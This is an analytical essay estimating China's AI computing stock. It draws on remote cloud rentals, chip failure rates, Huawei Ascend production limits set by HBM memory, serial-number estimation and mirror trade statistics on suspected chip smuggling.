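No comparable accounts exist for rented chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley Rein. The licensing system therefore produced no records of these rentals. The US government may not have a good figure either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad. When BIS announced its new rule in November, it did not say how much computing was involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

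ChinaTalk started from the clusters that reporters and researchers had found and scaled them up:

remote access = total of known clusters × multiplier for unknown clusters

ChinaTalk gave each cluster a range. The most important cluster is the one ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and others belong to projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. For a few sites, such as those of the Chinese company INF Tech, confirmed chip counts allowed a narrow range. For data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and press reports. It then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and from a range for the multiplier. The median result was 1,026,000 H100e.

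A single deal can noticeably change the estimate. The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that ByteDance uses 36,000 B200s through a Malaysian provider, Aolani Cloud. That is about 90,000 H100e, or 9% of ChinaTalk's total for remote access.

The multiplier matters even more, and there is very little evidence for it. King's total for reported deals was 670,000 H100e. Starting from that total, ChinaTalk would have needed a multiplier of about 1.5 to reach its central estimate and 2.7 to reach its upper end, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Reporters probably find most of the billion-dollar deals, so the missing compute is more likely to be in smaller contracts with smaller cloud companies. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pursuing such companies but could not tell how many had succeeded.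 Some may also be in the United States, where Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note.

Later estimates are similar. The Institute for Progress put remote access at about one million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of the study. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute, compared with 52% in ChinaTalk's count. This agreement should add little confidence, because the estimates all rely on the same few press reports about the same large clusters.

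The Institute for Progress differs from ChinaTalk on the rest of the total. It estimated that China had 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, which leaves 3.6 million inside the country, twice ChinaTalk's figure for about ten months earlier. China's domestic compute could have doubled in that time, because newer chips are much more powerful, but part of the gap is probably due to the institute starting from a higher number.

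### What the November 2026 rule does to the estimate

The new American rule affects future chips more directly than those already in place. It covers new shipments to data centres above the threshold of about 760 H100s. It also covers later changes of use, so a supplier cannot install chips for a local customer and then rent them to a Chinese one. Existing data centres that miss the February deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as Morrison Foerster quote it. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but it may matter less to an operator with one full data centre and no plans to expand.

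The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying American company. The first four are in the region where ChinaTalk found most of China's remote access. The forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 came out before the rule and now looks much too high, unless BIS grants many licences.

Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At the price of Tencent's Japanese deal ($1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s), this would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e. The conversion is crude because the contracts may differ in length. Some of the money was probably for chips not yet installed, so the loss to China's existing remote access is likely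 smaller.

If Chinese firms split up their chips to stay under the threshold, they would need about 1,300 unconnected sites to keep a million H100e. Sites of that size are too small to train the largest models, but they can run models for users. This fits SemiAnalysis's suggestion that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run the finished models abroad.

Treating every chip that leaves the remote-access term as lost to China could make an estimate too low. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell chips. If an American or Malaysian company buys them, China's total falls. If a smuggler buys them, they move to the smuggling term, and they may become more useful to China because no outside operator can cut off access. An estimate for 2027 that lowers the remote-access term should therefore allow for more smuggling.

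The rule will also change what outsiders can observe. Licence applications should give BIS its first systematic records of Chinese customers, although it may not publish them. If companies that continue without a licence hide their deals better, the press will report fewer of them, and the multiplier for unknown clusters should rise even as actual remote access falls.

### Storage, breakdowns and repair

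ChinaTalk's count treats every chip China has acquired as being in use. Some are certainly in storage. Megaspeed's warehouses may have held tens of thousands of chips while other Chinese firms were desperate for them. Stored chips could still go into service later, so it makes sense to count them in the stock and allow for them when estimating use.

Broken chips are a different matter, and ChinaTalk did not deduct any. The A100s that China bought before October 2022 are too few to affect the total much, but younger chips fail too. The simplest way to turn the lifespan of three to six years that Epoch AI considers typical into a failure rate is to assume that the same share of chips drops out each year, which means about a sixth for an average life of six years and a third for three:

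share still working = (1 − annual failure rate) ^ age in years

The table applies both rates to the chips inside China at the end of 2025. The ages are rough midpoints of the periods in which China acquired each group, and all other figures are in H100e.

| Group | Acquired | Average age | Working if 1/6 fail each year | Working if 1/3 fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and AMD's equivalent | 63,000 | 4 years | 30,000 | 12,000 |
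| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | 2.5 years | 98,000 | 56,000 |
| H20 and AMD's equivalent | 245,000 | 1.25 years | 195,000 | 148,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 1.5 years | 107,000 | 76,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 0.5 years | 285,000 | 255,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 1 year | 754,000 | 603,000 |
| Total | 1.82 million | | 1.47 million | 1.15 million |

The stock inside China falls by 19% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one. Remote access stays the same, assuming cloud companies replace broken chips for their tenants, so the total drops from 2.8 million to 2.5 or 2.2 million.

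The higher failure rate probably overstates losses. Some owners elsewhere shorten the typical lifespan by retiring working chips when better ones are available, but Chinese firms that cannot easily buy better chips have good reason to keep the old ones running. The timing of failures also matters a great deal, because most of China's chips are so new. In the OECD's example, hardly any assets fail in their first few years. If every chip lasted exactly three years, China would have lost only its A100s and a few A800s by the end of 2025, and the stock would be about 1.75 million. The same average life can therefore mean a loss of 4% or 37%, depending on when chips fail.

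This will change as the chips age. Even at the lower failure rate, China would lose about 245,000 H100e of its existing stock during 2026, six times what the 40,000 licensed H200s have added.

Smuggled chips may fail more often, or stay broken for longer, because Nvidia won't service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware. If a third of smuggled chips and a sixth of other chips failed each year, the stock inside China would be 1.41 million H100e instead of 1.47 million. That difference of about 60,000 H100e is much smaller than the uncertainty over how many chips smugglers brought in. The lack of official repairs could do more damage to individual training runs, since one faulty chip can disable a whole server until someone fixes it.

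## Domestic production inferred from scarce inputs

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips, but it is privately owned and does not publish how many it sells. No foreign seller's accounts reveal the number either, as Nvidia's do for imported chips. However, every AI chip needs a few parts that are hard to get, and outsiders can often estimate how many of those parts reached Huawei. The scarcest one limits how many chips the company can finish:

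maximum output = lowest value, across all essential inputs, of (supply × yield ÷ amount needed per chip)

If every part survives manufacturing in working order (a yield of 100%), a workshop with 1,000 bicycle frames and 1,200 wheels can build 600 bicycles, and more frames would not help. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who also developed the kind of input-output table that the CIA used for the Soviet economy. It suits an estimator with poor data, who only has to measure the scarcest input well.

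### Wafers and memory

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, equal to about 0.8 H100e. It contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Each stack is made of memory dies bonded on top of one another.

Factories print dies on round wafers 30 cm across and then cut them apart. A 910C die covers about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. Most of them don't work. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the bank Mizuho put the yield at around 30%. Large dies fail more often than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, then:

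share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of a factory's small phone dies (137 mm²) work, only 12% of its 800 mm² dies would. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 910C's dies would work, so Mizuho's figure of 30% may be too high.

According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Suppose it devoted 20,000 of them to 910Cs for a year:

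20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 30% ≈ 5.8 million working dies, enough for 2.9 million chips

At a yield of 18%, SMIC could still supply 1.7 million chips. (Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers would give millions of dies a month. They probably meant a year, since that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies even if every one works.)

Memory sets a far lower limit. The same article forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026:

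2 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip = 250,000 chips

Memory would therefore limit Huawei to less than a tenth of the chips that the dies allow. Doubling SMIC's yield would not raise that limit, but another 100,000 HBM stacks would add 12,500 chips. Consistent with this, Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on chipmaking machines or on access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Such a request is better evidence of a shortage than a public statement, because a government gains little by bargaining for something it doesn't need.

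### How much memory China can make

CXMT does not publish its HBM output. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and expected it to use nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. They assumed that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the output survives stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%.

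They checked the wafer figure against the documents CXMT filed before selling shares to the public, which show that ordinary memory brought in roughly 99% of its revenue in 2025. A company that devotes 2% of its wafers to HBM and loses most of the output would have about that revenue split. The prospectus doesn't mention HBM, but this is weaker evidence of low production, since a company that hopes to avoid American sanctions has good reason not to advertise it.

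Estimates of chip output from wafer counts also depend on when the wafers were started. Epoch AI uses the same wafer figures and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip. If CXMT's HBM production climbs steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it starts about 210,000 wafers that year, but only those started by the end of July can go into chips finished in 2026. Adding wafers started in the last five months of 2025 gives a total of at most about 110,000 for those chips. Applying the December 2026 rate to the whole year would give 360,000, more than three times too many.

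CXMT could also switch more of its wafers to HBM, but ordinary memory is more profitable, and Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer yields over three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. The Chinese government could order the switch anyway, though CXMT would need more specialised equipment first. The limit on memory therefore depends partly on a political decision, which is difficult to forecast from factory data.

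### Stockpiled dies and memory

The calculation so far uses only what Chinese factories can make in a year. Huawei also bought large quantities of foreign parts before the United States cut off the supply, and a stockpile lets output exceed what a year's new inputs would allow:

inputs used this year = new supply + stock at the start of the year − stock at the end

The dies came from TSMC, which American rules barred from making AI chips for Huawei. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, and obtained 2.9 million dies. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) gives a lower figure. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million.

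We cannot tell from the payment which figure is right. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, Huawei would have received 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies. The higher figure would mean that 72% of those dies worked, and the lower one that about half did. TSMC could plausibly have achieved either yield.

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that China acquired in total. Some memory kept arriving afterwards inside finished chips. A company called Faraday had HBM packaged next to a cheap processor, which made it legal to export as a finished chip, and Chinese buyers could then melt the weak solder and remove the memory.

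Epoch AI worked out how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of chips survive packaging, the step that joins dies and memory. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, which needs four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs:

stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

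stacks left = 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million

further 910Cs = 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The result is fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The remainder would support 150,000 chips if Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and 410,000 if it received 90%. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect.

Adding up inputs over several years avoids some of this trouble, since Huawei can't have used more parts than it ever acquired. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs (which have one die each) and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. With 20% lost in packaging, these would have needed 2.4 million dies and 9.5 million memory stacks. Both fit within the 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks that China is thought to have obtained abroad, so Huawei could have made all of these chips without any dies from SMIC.

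In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies that year for a million of Huawei's 910C chips and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected many of the dies to sit unused for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If they were right, China now has a reserve of finished dies, and a large delivery of smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output within months.

### Why the estimates for 2026 differ

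Patel and colleagues forecast that domestic memory would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026, or about 200,000–240,000 H100e. Grunewald also thought Chinese factories could make plenty of dies but not enough HBM. He expected Ascends made in China to provide about a quarter of the compute the country would acquire in 2026, which comes to roughly 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than four times as high. The H100e figures in the rows below are approximate conversions.

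| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from earlier years | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Estimates of how many chips can be made with Chinese HBM agree fairly well. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is close to the earlier forecast, although these chips are slower than the 910C and use less memory. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets only 75% of CXMT's output, because other Chinese chipmakers want HBM too.

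Much of the gap comes from the stockpile. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. But the shipments they estimated for 2024 and 2025 would have needed only about eight million of the 13 million stacks, so their forecast holds only if packaging losses and other chipmakers used up much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that enough remained for 280,000 910Cs. It adds another 150,000, reasoning that memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save part of its stock. This addition is speculative because it rests on unusually high revenue at Faraday and another Samsung distributor, which Epoch AI converted into a quantity of memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

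The other large difference is the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed to avoid HBM. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low memory bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The bottleneck formula assumes that every chip needs the same parts in fixed amounts, so it fails when a manufacturer substitutes parts, as Huawei appears to have done. The CIA's forecast of Soviet oil output failed similarly. A limit on HBM therefore limits only chips that use HBM, and the estimator has to keep checking whether the manufacturer has found a substitute.

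Measuring compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) doesn't capture this substitute's lower memory bandwidth. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it is better suited to processing users' questions than to generating answers.

Once memory stops being the limit, die supply might become the next one. Huawei has reduced that risk by using smaller dies, of about 400 mm², in the 950 series. About 143 of these fit on a wafer. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, 35% would work, giving 50 good dies per wafer, compared with 14 for the 910C. The 1.07 million 950-series chips in the table would then need about 4,400 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Die supply would therefore allow Huawei to make several times as many 950PRs.

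Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weak confirmation, because half of the total is the 950PR, and Epoch took that figure from a press report of Huawei's own plans. Epoch estimated the rows for chips with HBM by counting inputs, but nobody has independently bounded the number of 950PRs.

### 200,000 chips or 812,000?

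The official American estimate of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 was far below what the industry reported. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was about to deliver more than 800,000.

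| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | Forecast shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Wall Street Journal, in TrendForce | over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of the 910B and 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend shipments, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced |
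| IDC, in Khaleej Times | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |

Counting dies as chips can double a total, because each 910C has two dies. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarises a report that Huawei wanted to double its output of 910Cs to 600,000 in 2026 and planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of the 653,000 in the table, so one of these sources may have counted dies. Even if IDC counted dies, its 812,000 would be about 450,000 chips with Patel and colleagues' mix of models, which is still more than double Kessler's limit.

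The delay between making a chip and shipping it matters less. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers sell finished chips weeks or months after using the main parts, so some of the Ascends that Huawei shipped in early 2025 date from 2024. With yearly shipments growing by about 300,000, a three-month delay would change the total by only about 75,000. IDC's figure may include smaller Huawei chips outside the 910 series. If it includes many, its close match with the other totals is partly coincidence.

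A better explanation is that Kessler meant only chips with Chinese dies. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000", and chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's dies might not count as Chinese capacity. In that case both figures could be true, although Kessler's would be a poor guide to how many chips China was getting. His figure would still look low, because at a 30% yield, 200,000 910Cs need about 1,400 wafers a month, only 3% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of the year.

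The evidence favours a total near 800,000, though the estimates that support it may share sources. With the mix of models above, 805,000 chips equal about 570,000 H100e, while 200,000 910Cs equal only about 160,000. The difference is almost as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China.

Six months after Kessler's testimony, American officials were using a much higher estimate. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter opposing the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China, cites a report that the decision to allow the sale relied partly on estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Each estimate suited the policy of its time, since officials could use the low one to argue that export controls worked and the high one to argue that withholding Nvidia's chips was pointless.

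The bottleneck method casts serious doubt on the high number. Even two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the foreign stockpile held before Huawei used any of it. The officials may have considered only the supply of dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory.

### Counting from serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German production from the markings on captured equipment, without knowing anything about inputs. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a unit at the American embassy in London began studying these markings in early 1943. Intelligence reports at the time were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure. The markings included serial numbers, which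 the Germans used to trace defects and manage spare parts.

Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an outsider sees a random sample of k products, of which the highest number is m. The best simple estimate of the total, N, is:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The highest number in a sample, m, usually falls short of the true total, N. The k numbers in the sample divide the range up to m into gaps averaging about m/k, so the formula adds one more gap at the top. If five tanks carry the numbers 31, 88, 140, 215 and 260, the estimate is 260 + 52 − 1 = 311. A 95% interval runs from 260 to about 473 but narrows quickly as the sample grows. The typical error is roughly N/k, or about 5% of the total with 20 tanks.

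German records captured after the war showed how well the method had worked for monthly tank production:

| Month | Tanks actually made | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, but the other two were within 10%. Conventional intelligence estimates were wrong by a factor of four to eight.

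The analysts had to do much more than apply a formula. German authorities gave each tank manufacturer its own bands of numbers and did not always use them up, and each new model began at a fresh block of 100, so treating the numbers as one unbroken series would have counted tanks that never existed. Almost 60% of the sampled tyres came from aircraft, many of them shot down over Britain, although aircraft tyres made up only 15% of German tyre production. According to Ruggles and Brodie, once the analysts separated aircraft tyres from the rest, each manufacturer's share of the sample matched its estimated share of output.

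The analysts also estimated each factory's capacity from a bottleneck in tyre production, the number of moulds. They used the mould numbers on tyres to work out how many moulds each factory had. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could make in a day, so the analysts multiplied the two to get the factory's capacity. The nearest equivalent for Huawei would be to count SMIC's machines and use TSMC's production rates, but SMIC's lower yields would make the result too high.

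A random sample of 20 Ascend chips could in principle settle the dispute over 2025 production, if Huawei numbered the chips in sequence. The estimate would typically be off by about 40,000 chips out of 800,000, which is far more accurate than any estimate based on memory stacks.

Public accounts of Ascend teardowns name the makers of the parts but give no serial numbers. Patel and colleagues report that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies, but they don't say how many chips there were. If a third of all Ascends had SMIC dies, three chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies 30% of the time, but ten would do so less than 2% of the time. The samples may not be random either, because investigators get whatever chips they can buy. These may come from older batches or from a few resellers willing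 to talk, much as the early tyre sample came from wherever German aircraft crashed.

Huawei could easily defeat serial-number analysis by giving its chips random numbers, since it could still use a database to identify chips that customers return. German repair depots needed numbers in a set order so that mechanics could look them up in a printed catalogue.

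## Comparing trade records from both ends

Imported chips have to cross borders, and at each border two customs services may record them. Economists use mirror statistics, a country's trade as its partners record it, either to replace missing figures, as they do for North Korea, or to check a country's own figures for fraud. The difference between the two records is the mirror gap:

mirror gap = value the importing country records − value the exporting country records

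If Malaysia records $100 million of server exports to China and China records $160 million of server imports from Malaysia, smuggling could explain the $60 million gap, but so could ordinary differences in bookkeeping. Importers' figures are normally a little higher because they include freight and insurance, which exporters' figures don't. Customs officers also check imports more carefully than exports, since governments tax imports. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded in different years. If monthly exports double over a year, a one-month shipping delay lowers the importer's annual total by about 6%. The two customs services may also file the same machine under different product codes, or only one of them may count goods that are passing through.

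A much larger gap can arise because the two sides often record different countries. China's customs service records where goods originally came from, while Taiwan's records where they are going next. If a Taiwanese company sells a server to a Malaysian trader who sends it on to China, Taiwan correctly records an export to Malaysia and China correctly records an import from Taiwan.

### Missing imports

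Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, detected fraud without having to explain every other cause of a gap between trade records. For 1,663 products, they compared Hong Kong's record of its 1998 exports to China with China's record of its imports from Hong Kong. They checked whether the share missing from China's record was larger for products with higher Chinese import taxes. An importer's incentive to cheat grows with the tax rate, but freight costs and clerical errors should not. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion.

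A change in China's furniture tax rates provides a small natural experiment. In 1996, rates on similar pieces differed by 20 percentage points on average. The gap between the two sides' trade records was 64% higher for the highest-taxed pieces than for the lowest-taxed, close to the 60% that the general result would predict. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and this difference shrank to about 3%.

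Importers cheated mainly by relabelling. The gap was larger for products similar to others with lower taxes, which suggests that importers declared them as the lower-taxed products. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this, they found no evidence that importers had under-reported total quantities.

For the typical product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exports to China, apparently because Chinese officials mistook some goods from elsewhere for Hong Kong's own. An analyst who looked only at the average gap would have concluded that there was no evasion. Including the goods that Hong Kong passed on from other countries would have caused the opposite error, since Hong Kong's exports would then have been 7.5 times China's recorded imports. With those goods left out, the two totals agreed to within 20%.

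A change in the gap can be informative even when its size is not. The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump's Tariffs Last Year* reports that the United States used to record more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States, as one would expect from freight costs alone. The gap reversed around 2020, after President Trump's first tariffs gave American importers a reason to under-report. By 2025 the United States recorded $112 billion less than China did, and Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) lists fraud among the possible explanations.

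### Exports lost on the way to Armenia

An export ban either applies to a product or doesn't, so researchers can't rank products by the strength of the ban as Fisman and Wei ranked them by tax. They can instead compare the gap before and after a ban begins. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, did this for the sanctions that the European Union imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The sanctions covered at least part of about 2,200 product groups. The economists couldn't use Russia's own figures because, as they had noted in *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023), Russia had suspended its trade statistics.

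European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose sharply within months of the invasion of Ukraine. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods from Europe can reach them by crossing Russian territory. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports to the three countries recorded by EU countries and Britain with the imports the three recorded from them. From 2017 to 2021 the two figures were nearly identical for a typical product. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and in 2023 it fell further. More than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe for these countries but never appeared in their import records.

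For some products, most of the reported exports were missing from the importers' records. Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic had recorded between 89% and 110% of Europe's reported exports to them of one type of vehicle part, but in 2022 they recorded only 30%. For certain engine parts, the share fell from 95% to 17% in a year.

To separate the effect of sanctions from other disruption caused by the war, the economists used a triple difference:

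effect = (change for sanctioned goods − change for other goods) in the three countries − the same difference in the rest of the world

Suppose the share of exports that arrives falls by 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods and 30 for other goods in the three countries, while nothing changes elsewhere. The estimated effect of the sanctions would be a fall of 20 percentage points. In the actual data, this share fell by about 30% more for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned goods, and 18% more for goods with both civilian and military uses.

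Several checks supported the result. The gap had not been widening before 2022, and the economists found no similar change in Europe's trade with India. The effect was about a tenth as large in other neutral countries bordering the customs union. When the EU restricted the transit of military-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods fell relative to losses of other goods.

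Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the additional exports to the three countries never arrived. The goods presumably stayed in Russia, although no customs record places them there. The additional exports amounted to less than 10% of the direct trade that Europe had stopped with Russia, but for more than 450 product lines they replaced over half of it. An embargo can therefore work well on average and still fail for a crucial product, which could be AI chips.

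Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, reported a more modest result. Countries that imported more of a sanctioned product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia, but only slightly more. In Kazakhstan, where the relationship was strongest, a 1% rise in imports from the EU went with a 0.036% rise in exports to Russia. If Kazakhstan imported $100 million of a product from the EU and sold $10 million of it to Russia, another $1 million of imports would go with only $3,600 more in sales to Russia.

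The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Ito started from the imports that the transit countries recorded, so the data never included goods that disappeared in Russia on the way to Kazakhstan. The study of individual transit countries also left out Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic. Ito's result is good evidence that few goods went through Kazakh customs and back out to Russia, but it provides little evidence about goods that never went through Kazakh customs.

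Both studies found that Russia replaced far more of its lost imports by buying from other suppliers, especially China and Turkey, than by smuggling. By Ito's count, purchases from other suppliers had made up for almost all of the fall in EU exports by 2023. China has fewer alternative sources of advanced AI chips, and memory supply limits Huawei's output, so smuggling may matter more to China than it did to Russia.

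### Seventy-five times Taiwan's figure

The more reliable record is usually the one kept by the side with less reason to lie. In Fisman and Wei's study, the Chinese importers were cheating, so Hong Kong's figures were the better guide. Smugglers of AI chips mostly have to deceive officials outside China, such as those in Malaysia, which introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. The smugglers' customers in China have less reason to lie, so China's import records may list servers that no exporter admits sending there.

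Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2026, report that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. They present the figure as evidence that smuggling is undeniable, but they also explain that China counts servers that arrive through a third country as coming from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts them as exports to that third country. This difference alone can produce a ratio of 75. Suppose Taiwanese companies ship $1 million of ordinary servers straight to China and another $74 million to distributors in Malaysia, who legally resell them to Chinese customers. China would record $75 million from Taiwan, and Taiwan would record $1 million to China.

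The ratio also depends heavily on the small amount of direct trade. If direct shipments were $2 million and indirect ones $73 million, the ratio would fall to 37.5, although China would receive the same total. A ratio of 75 shows that nearly all the Taiwanese servers in China's records arrived indirectly, but not how many arrived or whether the trade was legal.

A smuggling case shows how the ratio arises. According to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, prosecutors say that 74 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips reached China, with 50 going through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. If everyone had filled in customs forms truthfully, Taiwan would have recorded 16 servers to China and China would have recorded 74 from Taiwan, a ratio of 4.6.

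The table compares what four sets of records would contain in five situations. A dash means that no entry appears.

| What happens to a Taiwanese server | Taiwan's exports | Malaysia's imports | Malaysia's exports | China's imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passes through Malaysia with honest paperwork | To Malaysia | From Taiwan | To China | From Taiwan |
| A Malaysian trader hides the onward shipment | To Malaysia | From Taiwan | – | From Taiwan |
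| It goes straight to China on papers that name Malaysia | To Malaysia | – | – | From Taiwan |
| A smuggler takes it from Malaysia into China undeclared | To Malaysia | From Taiwan | – | – |
| It stays in Malaysia, where a Chinese firm rents it | To Malaysia | From Taiwan | – | – |

The first three situations all widen the gap between Taiwan's and China's figures by the same amount, even though the first is legal for an ordinary server. Telling them apart requires Malaysia's records. A server that disappears between Taiwan and Malaysia is like the vehicle parts that never reached Armenia.

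*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Malaysian and Chinese records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Freight and insurance could not plausibly account for a sixfold difference. This gap is better evidence of diversion than the Taiwanese ratio because it shows that export records that should exist are missing.

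The rule on origin still allows an innocent explanation. If China counts these servers as Malaysian because they were made there, some may have arrived through distributors in Singapore or Hong Kong. Malaysia would then have correctly recorded them as exports to those places. Factories in Malaysia assemble ordinary servers, often from parts shipped from China, according to the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES. Juniewicz is appropriately cautious in saying that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

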